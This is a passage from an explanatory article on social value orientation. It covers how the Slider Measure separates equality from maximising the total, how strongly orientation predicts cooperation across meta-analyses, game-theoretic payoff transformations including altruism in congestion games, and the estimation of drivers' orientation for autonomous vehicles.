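The check catches many careless people but not all. If someone picks an end at random on each of the six items, 24 of the 64 possible sets of answers are transitive, so more than a third of such people would pass. In the data from Liu and colleagues, 10% of participants failed. If random answering caused all those failures, as many as 6% more could have answered this way and passed. People who mark every midpoint also pass, because they express no preference between any two allocations, so researchers should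 look for that pattern separately.

### Equality or the largest total

A person who wants equal payoffs scores 37.48°, and one who wants the largest total can score 37.09°, so the main score cannot be used to distinguish these motives. Of the six primary items, only item 4 requires different answers from them, 63/68 from the first person and 50/100 from the second. An altruistic person would also choose 50/100.

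The nine secondary items all cross the line of equal payoffs. On three of them, the total is the same everywhere, so only a preference for equality gives a prosocial person a reason to stop at the equal split. On the other six, the total is largest at one end. On the item that runs from 50/100 to 100/90, for example, someone who wants the largest total chooses 100/90, while someone who wants equality chooses 94/91, the most equal option printed, giving up six points while the stranger gains one.

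The end with the largest total is also the best for the chooser on three of those six items, and the best for the stranger on the other three. So a person who wants the largest total can look selfish or altruistic on a single item. But across all six, someone who wants the most for themselves will choose the largest total on only three.

To summarise the answers, Murphy and colleagues measure how far a person's choices are, on average, from the most equal allocations and from those with the largest total. They divide the first distance by the sum of the two. This index is 0 for someone who always chooses equality and 1 for someone who always chooses the largest total. The software by Crosetto and colleagues calculates the same index but calls it the "inequality aversion score", although a higher value means less inequality aversion. It also records −99 for people to whom the index does not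 apply, and researchers need to remove those values before calculating an average.

The split of 54% to 45% in favour of equality among their 79 consistently prosocial participants comes from dividing this index at 0.5, where one person fell exactly. The most common result was nevertheless a perfect preference for the largest total, which 29% showed. The people closer to equality were more spread out, so many of them probably wanted some of both. (Murphy and colleagues give the median as 0.571, which cannot be right if more than half the group scored below 0.5.)

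Liu and colleagues note that concern for others' outcomes and concern for equality tend to occur in the same people, which is a reason not to treat the two groups as opposites. The index measures only the balance between the two motives, so someone who cares a great deal about both can get the same value as someone who cares a little about both. Still, the motives can lead to opposite choices. For example, a group might consider a new way of sharing out work that raises its total earnings but benefits some members far more than others. People who want the largest total would support it, and people who want equality might reject it. A study that labeled them all "prosocial" could find no relationship between orientation and support, even though both groups had strong views. When a larger total conflicts with a more equal distribution, the secondary items are well worth the few extra minutes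 they take.

### When to use the score and when to use a type

Murphy and colleagues advise against converting scores into types, and for most statistical analysis they are right. The conversion puts someone at 23° in the same type as someone at 57° but in a different type from someone at 22°. It also makes small changes in score look large. Between waves of the study by Frei and colleagues, 14% to 22% of participants changed type, although many may have moved only slightly across a boundary. Frei and colleagues kept the continuous score for their main analysis.

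Types are more defensible for describing a sample or comparing it with older studies that report only types. They can also suit a theory about distinct motives, such as one predicting that competitive people will reject an offer that benefits both sides but benefits the other side more. The peaks near 10° and 35° give some support to dividing people into prosocial and proself, because the boundary between the two types falls between those peaks. There is much less support for using all four types in a statistical comparison. Frei and colleagues found only one altruistic participant, in one wave, and few competitive ones.

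A researcher who uses types should fix the boundaries before looking at the results and report the continuous analysis as well. It is also sensible to repeat the comparison between prosocial and individualistic people without those who scored within a few degrees of the 22.45° boundary. If the difference disappears, it depended on the people whose labels were least informative.

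## How well a score predicts cooperation

People with higher SVO scores cooperate more in social dilemmas, but there are many exceptions. The best-known estimate comes from *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009), which combined 82 studies and found a correlation of 0.30 between orientation and cooperation. A correlation of 0 would mean that orientation doesn't help predict who cooperates, and 1 would mean that it predicts cooperation perfectly.

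If half the people in a group are prosocial, half are proself, and half of the whole group cooperate, a correlation of 0.30 means that 65% of the prosocial people cooperate, compared with 35% of the proself people. In a group like this, the gap in percentage points is the correlation times 100. Guessing each person's choice from their type would be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. Researchers often describe the same relationship by saying that type explains 9% of the variation in cooperation (0.30 squared), which makes it seem much weaker.

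Balliet and colleagues call this a small to medium effect. Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020), in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, use newer guidelines that count 0.20 as moderate and 0.30 as large. A more useful comparison may be the correlation between people's behaviour in one game and their behaviour in another, which *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) puts at around 0.40. A few minutes of allocation choices are therefore only slightly less informative than watching the same person play a different game.

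### Money, type of game and repetition

The correlation between SVO scores and cooperation was 0.39 in studies that did not pay participants and 0.23 in studies that did. One possible reason is that cooperating costs nothing when the money is imaginary, so people can act on mild preferences that they would set aside if the money were real. Another is that unpaid games are more like the SVO test, which most researchers also run with imaginary money. The 0.23 figure is the better guide to what people do when they have something to lose.

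Murphy and colleagues found almost the same figure when they tested the Slider Measure on 100 people, who then played the prisoner's dilemma once with an anonymous partner. A lottery decided whose choices would earn real money. The correlation between score and choice was 0.239. With so few people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.42, but later studies found similar correlations. Pletzer and colleagues list six that compared Slider scores with cooperation, with 1,370 participants in total. Their correlations range from 0.16 to 0.30, with an average of 0.20 when weighted by study size. Researchers who plan to use the Slider Measure would do better to expect a correlation near 0.2 than one of 0.3.

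Balliet and colleagues also compared give-some and take-some games. In a give-some game, each person decides how much to contribute to something everyone shares, such as public broadcasting. In a take-some game, each person decides how much to take from a shared supply, such as a fishing ground. The correlation between social value orientation and cooperation was 0.29 in give-some games and 0.22 in take-some games.

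Orientation predicted cooperation about equally well in one-shot games (a correlation of 0.31) and repeated games (0.29), although it had been expected to matter more in games that people play only once. This result is less secure than it looks, because it depends on which studies one includes.

### The studies that journals did not publish

In *Is there evidence of publication biases in JDM research?*, Renkewitz, Fuchs and Fiedler (2011) compared the 61 of the 82 studies that had been published with the 21 that had not. Every published study, but only about half of the unpublished ones, had a result that would occur by chance less than 10% of the time if orientation made no difference. The average correlation was 0.35 in the published studies and 0.21 in the unpublished ones.

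We would expect this if journals reject studies that find little, or if researchers never submit them. Balliet and colleagues had reduced the problem by finding unpublished work, but they are unlikely to have found all of it. Renkewitz and colleagues therefore tried several statistical corrections based on the tendency of small studies to be published only when their results are large. Applied to all 82 studies, the corrections gave estimates of 0.16, 0.24 and 0.30. At 0.16, the split in the example above would be 58% to 42%.

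Such corrections are rough, and Renkewitz and colleagues do not present any of them as the true value. They are confident that the relationship exists because it was positive in every study except one, where it was negligible. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a review of research on shared resources, cites the 2009 meta-analysis as showing that prosocial people cooperated "significantly more" in 81 of 82 papers. That cannot be right if about ten of the unpublished results were not significant. The review probably confused significant results with positive ones, since 81 studies found a positive relationship.

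Publication bias also affects the comparison between one-shot and repeated games. In published studies, the correlation was 0.40 in one-shot games and 0.28 in repeated ones. Adding unpublished studies lowered the one-shot correlation but barely changed the one for repeated games. Orientation may well matter more in one-shot games, but the bias affects the two types of game too unevenly for these studies to settle the question.

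Thielmann and colleagues later analyzed a far larger set of data, covering 42,779 people in 248 samples. They estimated a correlation of 0.26 across six kinds of game and 0.28 for social dilemmas alone, slightly below the 2009 figure. Because results varied widely, they calculated that the true correlation in a new setting could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.53. The average is therefore a weak guide to any particular game or population.

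More recent international projects, such as the one by Liu and colleagues, have mostly taught us about orientation itself. *Cross-national social preferences across 25 nations* uses the Slider Measure to record how people divide money with someone from each of 25 countries. Neither project is a reason to raise or lower the estimate for social dilemmas.

### Orientation and other personality traits

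Thielmann and colleagues compared 51 traits, and social value orientation had the strongest relationship with prosocial behaviour in games. The table shows social value orientation beside some of the other traits.

| Trait | Correlation with prosocial behaviour | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Social value orientation | 0.26 | 248 |
| Guilt proneness | 0.22 | 24 |
| Honesty-humility (a tendency to be fair and sincere) | 0.20 | 80 |
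| Concern for others | 0.16 | 49 |
| Readiness to trust | 0.14 | 144 |
| Inequality aversion | 0.13 | 40 |
| Agreeableness (Big Five) | 0.12 | 128 |

SVO's lead over other traits is partly due to how researchers measure them. They measure most of the other traits with questionnaires, in which people rate how well statements describe them. An SVO test asks people to divide money with a stranger, as do many of the games. Thielmann and colleagues warn that this similarity probably explains some of the high correlation. For example, someone who treats every task with numbers as a puzzle about maximising points would look selfish in both the test and the game, whatever they are like with other people.

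The test's similarity to economic games helps researchers who only want to predict behaviour in those games, but it weakens the correlation as evidence that the test detects a general concern for others. The correlation for guilt proneness, 0.22, is nearly as high and more surprising, because measuring guilt proneness doesn't involve asking anyone to divide money.

The pattern across games suggests that the test nevertheless measures something specific. The correlation was 0.32 in the dictator game, where one person divides a sum and the other has no say. It was 0.40 for people deciding how much to return to someone who had entrusted them with money, although that figure comes from only six samples. In an ultimatum game, one person proposes a division and the other accepts it or refuses, in which case both get nothing. The correlation for people responding to the proposal was −0.03. Accepting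 raises both payoffs, so an individualistic person and a person who wants a large total both have reason to accept. If the test simply identified people who like to appear agreeable, we would expect higher scorers to accept more often.

The strength of someone's preference matters too. *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, a meta-analysis of eight studies with 5,232 people, found that strongly prosocial people cooperate quickly and strongly individualistic people defect quickly. People with weaker preferences take longer and make less extreme choices, so a score near the boundary between types probably predicts behavior poorly.

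### Expecting the other person to cooperate

Even a perfect measure of preferences would leave some cooperation unexplained, because people in a dilemma also have to guess what others will do. In 1977 Pruitt and Kimmel proposed the goal/expectation hypothesis, which holds that people cooperate when they want mutual cooperation and expect the other side to cooperate. Someone who wants mutual cooperation but doubts the other side may still defect, for fear of being left with nothing.

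Preferences and expectations could work together in two ways. Expecting others to cooperate might increase cooperation only among people who want to cooperate, since a selfish player who expects cooperation can exploit it. Prosocial people might also be more optimistic about others, which would explain part of their extra cooperation. Bogaert, Boone and Declerck (2008), in *Social value orientation and cooperation in social dilemmas*, proposed a model that includes both ideas. In their view, prosocial people need signs that they can trust the other side, while proself people need a personal incentive to cooperate.

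Pletzer and colleagues tested both ideas. They combined 33 studies covering 4,793 people and found that prosocial people expected more cooperation than proself people, by about 0.4 standard deviations. The average prosocial person was therefore more optimistic than roughly two-thirds of proself people. The gap was much the same whether or not researchers paid the participants, whether the game was one-shot or repeated, and whether people played in pairs or larger groups. A correction for missing studies reduced the gap to 0.3, although the published and unpublished studies had almost identical averages.

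Psychologists have offered several explanations for this optimism. People may assume that others are like themselves. Proself people may also bring about the behaviour they expect, because if they compete with everyone they meet, they will mostly see people compete back, while prosocial people see a mixture of cooperation and competition. In a third account, people also assume that others are like themselves, but individualistic people do so most because they share the common belief that everyone is out for themselves. The studies of cooperation cannot decide between these accounts, since they measured what people expected others to do and not what they thought others wanted.

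To find out how much the optimism contributes to cooperation, Pletzer and colleagues used three correlations:

- Orientation and expectations: 0.207
- Expectations and cooperation: 0.626
- Orientation and cooperation: 0.317

Prosocial and proself people with the same expectations still differ in how much they cooperate, so adjusting the second figure for orientation lowers it slightly, to about 0.585. Multiplying this by 0.207 gives 0.121, the part of the link between orientation and cooperation that runs through expectations, and leaves 0.196 that does not. On this model, about 38% of the relationship comes from prosocial people being more optimistic, and the rest comes from other differences, presumably including their preferences.

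The calculation assumes that expectations cause cooperation. The same three numbers would fit a model in which people decide first and then justify their choice, for instance by telling the researcher, and perhaps themselves, that the other player was going to defect anyway. Pletzer and colleagues doubt this alternative for two reasons. An earlier meta-analysis of 104 studies found the same correlation whether researchers asked about expectations before or after the choice, and experiments that raised people's expectations also raised their cooperation. The experiments are the stronger evidence, because people asked beforehand may already have made up their minds. Some of the 0.626 probably still reflects self-justification, in which case the share that runs through expectations is smaller than two-fifths.

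There is less support for the idea that expectations matter only to prosocial people, because proself people also cooperate much more when they expect others to cooperate. In the ten studies that reported the two groups separately, the correlation between expecting cooperation and cooperating was 0.684 for prosocial people and 0.581 for proself people. This gap could easily be due to chance, but ten studies are too few to rule out a modest real difference.

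This is puzzling if proself people are as selfish as the label suggests. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a purely individualistic player who expects the other to cooperate can get 12 by defecting and 8 by cooperating. He might cooperate in repeated games to keep a profitable partner, but that would not explain why the correlation for proself people was higher in one-shot games (0.650) than in repeated ones (0.439). Many people in the proself group may care somewhat about others, or feel bound to return a favour even when they would not offer one first. Self-justification could also produce the pattern. However, a 2010 experiment by Boone, Declerck and Kiyonari found that expectations affected only prosocial people, as theory predicts.

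A person's expectation about a particular game predicts their cooperation much better than their SVO score does, although it reveals less about what they want.

### Too few competitive people

Most of these results compare prosocial people with everyone else, because competitive people are rare. Pletzer and colleagues found no difference in expectations between competitive and individualistic people, but the 13 studies behind that comparison included only about 130 competitive people. More than half of them came from two studies, published in 1976 and 1992, and four of the studies had only two competitive people each. These data are compatible with a substantial difference in either direction.

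Newer studies that use the Slider Measure are unlikely to supply the missing evidence on competitive people, because the measure classes so few people as competitive. Often the only practical choice is to combine competitive and individualistic people into one "proself" group, but the findings then mostly describe individualistic people.

### Behaviour outside the laboratory

The meta-analyses concern games, usually between strangers who know exactly what each choice will pay. Much of the research comes from university laboratories, which tend to recruit students, and nearly half of the 33 studies that Pletzer and colleagues combined took place in the Netherlands or the United States. Pruitt and Kimmel warned that games encourage a strategic frame of mind that is typical of only some everyday situations.

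Some evidence suggests that orientation matters elsewhere. Pletzer and colleagues cite studies in which prosocial people gave more to good causes, volunteered more, helped more at work and behaved in more environmentally friendly ways. In Frei and colleagues' panel of American online workers, however, Slider scores correlated only weakly with how often people said they did things such as giving money to a homeless person.

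Weak correlations are common in this area, even for games that involve actual cooperation. Haesevoets and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found an average correlation of 0.14 between behaviour in games and behaviour in the field. If an SVO test predicts games imperfectly, and games predict everyday behaviour imperfectly, the test probably doesn't predict everyday behaviour well.

Haesevoets and colleagues suspected that scores predicted cooperation weakly partly because everything was measured only once. A single choice is a poor sample of how someone usually behaves. In the panel, people's choices in one round of the prisoner's dilemma correlated at only 0.33 with their choices two years later, about half the figure for the Slider Measure. No test could predict such an unstable choice very accurately.

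They therefore had 178 Belgian psychology students play eight versions each of three games and answer questions about twelve kinds of everyday behaviour. Some questions were close to real decisions, such as whether to give their name and address to register as a blood donor. In another question, they imagined living 40 kilometres from work and chose between a faster journey by car and a cleaner one by train. The rest covered matters such as past donations, recycling and political activism.

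In the prisoner's dilemma, the correlation between a single choice and a single everyday behaviour averaged 0.11. It was 0.28 between the total of all eight choices and a combined measure of all twelve behaviours. In the take-some game, the correlation was only 0.12 even after combining the choices and the behaviours. Combining the everyday behaviours also strengthened their relationship with SVO scores, which are already an average of several choices.

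The same reasoning applies to the laboratory results, where the eight choices in the prisoner's dilemma were consistent enough that their total should be far more reliable than any one of them. If people in the Slider Measure's own test were equally consistent, the correlation of 0.239 with one choice would rise to about 0.37 with a total of eight. This is a rough calculation, and the repeated games in the meta-analyses do not test it, because people in those games react to what their partners have just done. It suggests that a score predicts how often someone will cooperate over many occasions better than it predicts what they will do next.

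However, a measure that combines several behaviours may not correspond to anything a researcher wants to predict. The everyday behaviours in the Belgian study were often only weakly correlated. Willingness to give money to a charity correlated at 0.17 with willingness to volunteer, and at 0.12 with willingness to give blood. A test that predicts general helpfulness is of little use to a blood bank that wants to know who will donate. All twelve measures also relied on students' self-reports, and people who like to think of themselves as generous may exaggerate on all of them.

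## Working out what an orientation implies in a game

A preference angle describes how a person ranks fixed allocations, but in a game no player can pick an allocation alone. To predict what someone with a given angle will do, researchers use a payoff transformation. They replace each player's payoff from an outcome with the value that player places on everyone's payoffs, then analyse the new game as if all the players were selfish.

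### From the given game to the effective one

The social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out this method in 1978. They called the table of stated payoffs the given matrix and the table of transformed payoffs the effective matrix. MacCoun and Polcz illustrate the method with a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (T, R, P, S) of (12, 8, 4, 0). The table shows their transformation, which adds the two players' payoffs, next to the values of u for someone with a preference angle of 30°.

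| Own choice | Other's choice | Given payoffs (own, other's) | Sum | u at 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 8, 8 | 16 | 10.9 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 12, 0 | 12 | 10.4 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0, 12 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Defect | Defect | 4, 4 | 8 | 5.5 |

We can analyse either version of the game by holding the other player's choice fixed and comparing the two remaining rows. With the given payoffs, defecting is better against both a cooperator (12 versus 8) and a defector (4 versus 0), so two selfish players both defect. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. With the summed payoffs, cooperating is better in both comparisons (16 versus 12, and 12 versus 8), so the only equilibrium is for both to cooperate. The formula for u at 45° gives the same result because it multiplies every sum by 0.71, which leaves their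 order unchanged.

Each player has their own effective matrix. *Mutual support in games* (Colman, Körner and colleagues, 2011) treats each orientation as a different function of the two payoffs. If a player at 45° meets a selfish one in the game above, the first cooperates and the second defects, so they get 0 and 12 points respectively. The player at 45° is exploited but still prefers this result to 4 points each, because the total is larger.

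### Three prisoner's dilemmas

The angle at which cooperation becomes worthwhile depends on the payoffs. Someone who cooperates with a cooperator, instead of defecting, gives up T − R points and raises the other's payoff by R − S. By the formula for u, this is worth doing when

tan φ > (T − R) / (R − S)

Someone who cooperates with a defector gives up P − S and raises the other's payoff by T − P, which is worth doing when

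tan φ > (P − S) / (T − P)

The next table gives these thresholds for three games.

| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Cooperating with a cooperator pays above | Cooperating with a defector pays above |
|---|---|---|
| (12, 8, 4, 0) | 26.6° | 26.6° |
| (5, 3, 1, 0) | 33.7° | 14.0° |
| (5, 4, 2, 0) | 14.0° | 33.7° |

In the game (12, 8, 4, 0), people above 26.6° cooperate and people below it defect, whatever they think the other player will do, because a player who cooperates always gives up 4 points and gives the other player 8. Colman and colleagues describe a class of such dilemmas, in which each player can give up an amount c to give the other a larger amount b. The threshold in all of them is the angle whose tangent is c/b.

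In (5, 3, 1, 0), a player between 14.0° and 33.7° prefers to do the opposite of what the other player does. At 30°, defecting against a cooperator is worth 4.3 to the player and cooperating is worth 4.1, while against a defector, cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting 1.4. For two such players, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a game of chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If they settle on a stable pair of choices, one cooperates and the other defects.

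In (5, 4, 2, 0), the thresholds are in the opposite order, so a player whose angle lies between them wants to do the same as the other player. At 30°, if the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 5.5 and defecting 4.3. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting 2.7. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both stable. The sociologist Heckathorn (1996), in *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*, explains that a game with this order of payoffs is called an assurance game because assurance that the other will cooperate is enough to make each player cooperate. He obtained this order by making the good that people produce together depend more on everyone taking part, whereas here the stated payoffs stay the same and the players' concern for each other changes the order.

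Which of these patterns appears depends on the greed and fear that Liebrand and colleagues distinguished. The gain from exploiting a cooperator, T − R, measures greed, and the loss from cooperating with a defector, P − S, measures fear. When the two are equal, as in (12, 8, 4, 0), there is a single threshold. When they differ, there are two thresholds, and players between them are in a game of chicken if greed is larger and an assurance game if fear is larger.

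The same person at 30° will therefore cooperate in the first of these games, but in the other two their choice depends on what they expect the other player to do. Even someone at 45°, who wants the largest total, will defect against a cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs (10, 4, 2, 0), because 10 and 0 add up to more than 4 and 4. A claim that an orientation leads to cooperation needs to specify both the payoffs and the preference angle. A Slider score is a poor substitute for the angle, because a score of 37.09° fits angles on both sides of the thresholds at 26.6° and 33.7°.

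### How expectations enter the calculation

The effective matrix also shows how confident players need to be that the other will cooperate. In the game (5, 4, 2, 0), someone at 20° should cooperate only if they think the other player is at least 67% likely to do so. At 30°, a 17% chance is enough, so a stronger concern for the other player can make up for a lack of trust.

In (5, 3, 1, 0), trust has the opposite effect. Someone at 20° should cooperate only if they think the other is less than 33% likely to cooperate, and someone at 30° only if they think the other is less than 83% likely to. They cooperate to help a player who would otherwise get very little, and a cooperator's partner does not need that help. In (12, 8, 4, 0), expectations make no difference at any angle.

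This does not fit well with the strong positive correlation between expectations and cooperation that Pletzer and colleagues found. The formula for u produces such a relationship only in games where fear outweighs greed. Besides self-justification, a concern for equality could explain the correlation. Someone who cares only about minimizing the gap between the payoffs values the outcomes of the game (12, 8, 4, 0) at 0 when both players make the same choice and −12 when they choose differently. This person wants to match the other player in every prisoner's dilemma. If they also care a little about the total, they will prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but will still defect if they expect the other player to.

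### When concern for others makes everyone worse off

Suppose two people can each pay 3 to give the other 1. Two full altruists will both pay, since each cares only that the other gets 1 more, and each will lose 2. Heckathorn calls a game with this payoff order, T > P > R > S (here 1, 0, −2, −3), the altruist's dilemma. Two selfish players do better because they both defect, keeping their money and losing nothing.

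His example is his own extended family, whose senior members decided that the adults were spending too much on holiday presents for one another. They had everyone draw a name from a hat and buy a present for that person only. The example shows how generous acts can add up to a waste of money, though it does not show that the family were full altruists, since people also buy presents out of obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the more general point that people who each rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, may all achieve less than if they had not done so.

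Only people with an angle above 71.6° would give up 3 points so that another person gains 1, because they value another person's point at more than three of their own. Almost nobody has such an angle. Harm at more ordinary angles requires a different kind of game, which computer scientists have found in models of traffic.

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, study congestion games, in which people choose among roads or other shared resources that get slower as more people use them. Each player tries to minimise

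(1 − α) × own delay + α × everyone's total delay

The total includes the player's own delay, so this is the same as minimising one's own delay plus α times the sum of the others' delays. An α of 0 is a preference angle of 0°, and an α of 1 is 45°. The "price of anarchy" is the total delay in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total that the players could achieve. If the delay on every road rises in a straight line with the number of users, and all players have the same α, the price of anarchy is at most

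(5 + 4α) / (2 + α)

Chen and colleagues took this bound from earlier work and extended it to groups in which some players are more altruistic than others. The bound rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 2.8 at an α of 0.5 and 3 at an α of 1. They also show with an example that the bound is exact. Here is the example for an α of 0.5, with delays in minutes.

Three drivers each choose between a short route and a long one. On each of three main roads, every user adds 3 minutes to the journey of everyone on the road. On each of three side roads, every user adds 2. Each driver's short route is one main road and one side road, neither of which is on anyone else's short route. The long route uses the main roads from the other two drivers' short routes and the side road from one of them. If all three take their short routes, each journey lasts 5 minutes. If all three take their long routes, every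 main road has two users and every side road has one, so each journey lasts 6 + 6 + 2 = 14 minutes.

Now suppose all three are on the long routes and one considers switching. She would share her main road with both of the others and her side road with one of them, so her journey would take 9 + 4 = 13 minutes. Switching would save her a minute but delay one of the other drivers by two. A selfish driver switches anyway. The others then gain even more by switching too, and all three end up with journeys of 5 minutes. A driver with an angle above 26.6° stays where she is to avoid delaying the other driver. If all three are like her, they can remain stuck at 14 minutes each.

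They need not get stuck, because everyone taking the short route is also stable. Altruists object to more changes than selfish people do, so more outcomes are stable among them, including some very good ones. Chen and colleagues show that total delay in the best equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + α) times the lowest possible, a bound that falls from 2 for selfish players to 1 when α is 1. The figures of 2.5 and 3 each describe the worst network for a given level of altruism, which can be a different network each time, so the rise does not mean that every road network gets worse as its users become more considerate.

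In other congestion games, altruism only helps. When each of many drivers has a negligible effect on traffic and delays again rise linearly, the corresponding bound falls from 4/3 for selfish drivers to 1 at an α of 1. The economist Igal Milchtaich gives another example in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games*, where three players can divide their traffic between a short and a long route. Their total cost falls from 9.69 when they are selfish to the minimum of 9 when α reaches one third, and stays there. Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic study of which pattern is more common in practice.

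An earlier paper by the same economist, *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012), explains part of the difference. He found that a gradual increase in concern for others can lower everyone's actual payoffs only at an unstable equilibrium. Roughly, an equilibrium is stable in his sense if players who switch one by one to a slightly different strategy lose on average. In one of his examples, two competing firms choose how much to produce, and there are two equilibria. If each firm starts to give some weight to the other's profit, both firms' profits rise at the stable equilibrium and fall at the unstable one. This result is reassuring for people who can adjust their behaviour by small amounts, but it does not cover the three drivers, who have only two routes each.

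It would help the drivers to know which routes they are all supposed to take. Bilò and Vinci, in *Enhancing the Efficiency of Altruism and Taxes in Affine Congestion Games*, analyse players who have been told the best overall plan. Each player considers her own actual delay and the delay she would cause if everyone else followed the plan. When she gives the two equal weight, every equilibrium has the lowest possible total delay. A driver on the long route would see that she would delay the others if they took their short routes, and she would switch. But if players give the others more than two and a half times as much weight as themselves, the worst case is worse than with selfish players.

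### More than one other person

Colman and colleagues note that Kelley and Thibaut's interdependence theory defines the altruistic orientation only for two players. To apply the preference angle to a larger group, a researcher has to decide what "the other's payoff" means. Milchtaich uses the sum of the other players' payoffs, so a player maximises their own payoff plus r times that sum, where r is tan φ. Using the average is equally simple but can lead to different predictions.

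In a three-player prisoner's dilemma from Colman and colleagues, cooperating always costs the player 1 point and gives 1 point to each of the other two. If players weigh the sum of the others' payoffs, they count a gain of 2 and cooperate if their orientation is above 26.6°. If they weigh the average, they count a gain of 1 and cooperate above 45°. With 101 players, where cooperating still costs 1 point and gives 1 to each other player, the threshold for the sum drops to 0.6°, so even people with very little concern for others would cooperate, while the threshold for the average stays at 45°.

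When a fixed benefit is shared, the angle needed to contribute is higher if the orientation is applied to the others' average payoff instead of their sum. Suppose a player can pay 1 to give the others 2 in total, divided equally. With the sum, the threshold is 26.6° in a group of any size. With the average, it is 45° for two others and 78.7° for ten, because each of the ten receives only 0.2.

Which formula is more realistic depends on whether people's concern grows with the number of people affected. The usual tests of social value orientation cannot show whether it does, because they involve only one other person. The choice of formula also changes what an angle means. With two other people, someone at 45° who weighs the sum of their outcomes wants the largest total for the group. Someone at 45° who weighs the average gives each of the others half as much weight as themselves, and would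 need an angle of 63.4° to want the largest total.

Neither version accounts for how payoffs are distributed among the others, so giving 10 to one person and nothing to another has the same value as giving 5 to each. Full altruists face a related problem when the others want different things. Colman and colleagues analyse it using the Berge equilibrium, an outcome in which no player could get more even if all the others changed their choices. In a social dilemma of any size, the only Berge equilibrium is for everyone to cooperate. But some games have none, because the players cannot all do their best for each other at once.

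### Putting payoffs on the same scale

In ordinary game theory, the units of a player's payoffs do not matter. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by ten leaves the best choice the same, because the theory never adds one player's payoffs to another's. The formula for u does add them, so its result depends on the units. If a researcher records the other player's payoffs in (12, 8, 4, 0) in units a tenth of the size, they become 120, 80, 40 and 0, and the threshold for cooperation falls from 26.6° to 2.9°, although nothing about the situation has changed. MacCoun and Polcz therefore require outcomes "on a common metric of value" such as points, cookies or dollars.

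Measuring both people's outcomes in a common unit, such as dollars, may not be enough to show how much one cares about the other. Ten dollars can matter far more to a poor person than to a rich one, so someone who gives generously may care a great deal about others or may believe that the recipient needs the money more. A single choice between sums of money does not distinguish these reasons.

The problem is greater when people exchange different things. Chen and colleagues discuss tolls that charge drivers for the delay they cause others. A selfish driver who pays the toll may choose the same route as an altruist who pays nothing, but only if she minds losing the money as much as the altruist minds delaying other people. The model therefore needs a rate for converting money into time, and that rate can differ between drivers.

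It is also necessary to decide whether the other person's outcome means their payoff or their satisfaction, which may itself depend on how well others do. If A cares about B's satisfaction and B cares about A's, each definition refers to the other. In the simplest case this turns out to be harmless. Suppose that A's satisfaction is x + aV and B's is V = y + bU, where x and y are their payoffs, U is A's satisfaction, and a and b are the weights they give each other. Solving the two equations gives

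U = (x + ay) / (1 − ab)

If ab is less than 1, A ranks outcomes as if she cared only about the two payoffs and gave B's the same weight a. Chen and colleagues note that circular definitions like this one reduce to theirs under suitable conditions.

The choice of scale has no such solution. When the driver on the motorway brakes to let another car in, she loses some time and comfort, while the other driver may save time or avoid a crash. A model that doubles the value of the other driver's gain and halves tan φ to compensate predicts the same behaviour, so her choices alone cannot show which angle is hers.

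## Estimating drivers' orientation from how they move

Engineers who want to use social value orientation (SVO) in traffic cannot give each driver a test, so they have to estimate φ from how cars move. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, proposed a way to do this while the cars are still interacting. Their article brought SVO into automated driving. Paul Van Lange, whose account of prosocial people appears in the first section, edited it for the journal.

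Schwarting and colleagues set out to help automated cars predict how other drivers will behave. A car that cannot predict who will give way has to wait for a clear road, and in heavy traffic it may wait indefinitely to turn left across oncoming lanes. Hesitation also surprises other drivers. The researchers cite an analysis of Californian crashes involving automated cars, in which human drivers had hit the automated car from behind in 57% of cases.

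### From a path to an angle

Schwarting and colleagues first model what drivers want for themselves, treating a driver's reward as a weighted sum of features such as delay, comfort, distance from other cars and progress towards a destination. They learned the weights from recordings of human driving by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that best explain observed behaviour. They assume that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to the driver, so drivers usually do what suits them best but sometimes do something slightly worse.

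The next step is the formula for u from the first section, with rewards in place of points. When two cars meet, the first driver's utility at each moment is

cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

and the driver tries to maximise its sum over a short planning period.

Each driver's best path depends on what the other does, so Schwarting and colleagues treat the encounter as a game. The first driver picks the best path given the second driver's path, the second responds, and they keep adjusting until they reach a Nash equilibrium. Computing these rounds one by one could take too long in traffic, so the researchers instead combine the conditions that every driver's best choice must satisfy into a single optimisation problem. Solving it gives a predicted path for each car at any value of φ.

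They then compare the predicted paths with the observed one. The likelihood of each φ falls as the distance d between the two paths grows, following a bell curve:

likelihood of φ ∝ exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here σ sets how quickly the likelihood falls. Suppose σ is 2 metres, the path predicted at 0° is 4 metres from where the car really went, and the path predicted at 45° is 1 metre away. An angle of 45° is then about 6.5 times as likely as 0°. The automated car plans its own path using the most likely φ for each of the other drivers, and repeats the calculation as new observations arrive. Its designers choose the automated car's own φ separately.

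Schwarting and colleagues checked the method in a simulated merge with the other driver's φ set to 80°. While the two cars were far apart, the estimate was inaccurate and very uncertain. It moved quickly to the true value as the automated car neared the end of its lane, then drifted away again after the merge. Both errors occurred because cars that barely affect each other follow almost the same path whatever their drivers' angles, so every φ fits equally well. The check shows that the method can recover φ from a driver who follows the formula, but it doesn't test whether human drivers follow it.

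### The test on 92 merges

Schwarting and colleagues analysed 92 merges by human drivers from an on-ramp into congested traffic on US Highway 101, using NGSIM, a US government dataset of vehicle movements. They compared four models for predicting where the cars would go. The table gives each model's mean squared error in position, relative to that of the first model.

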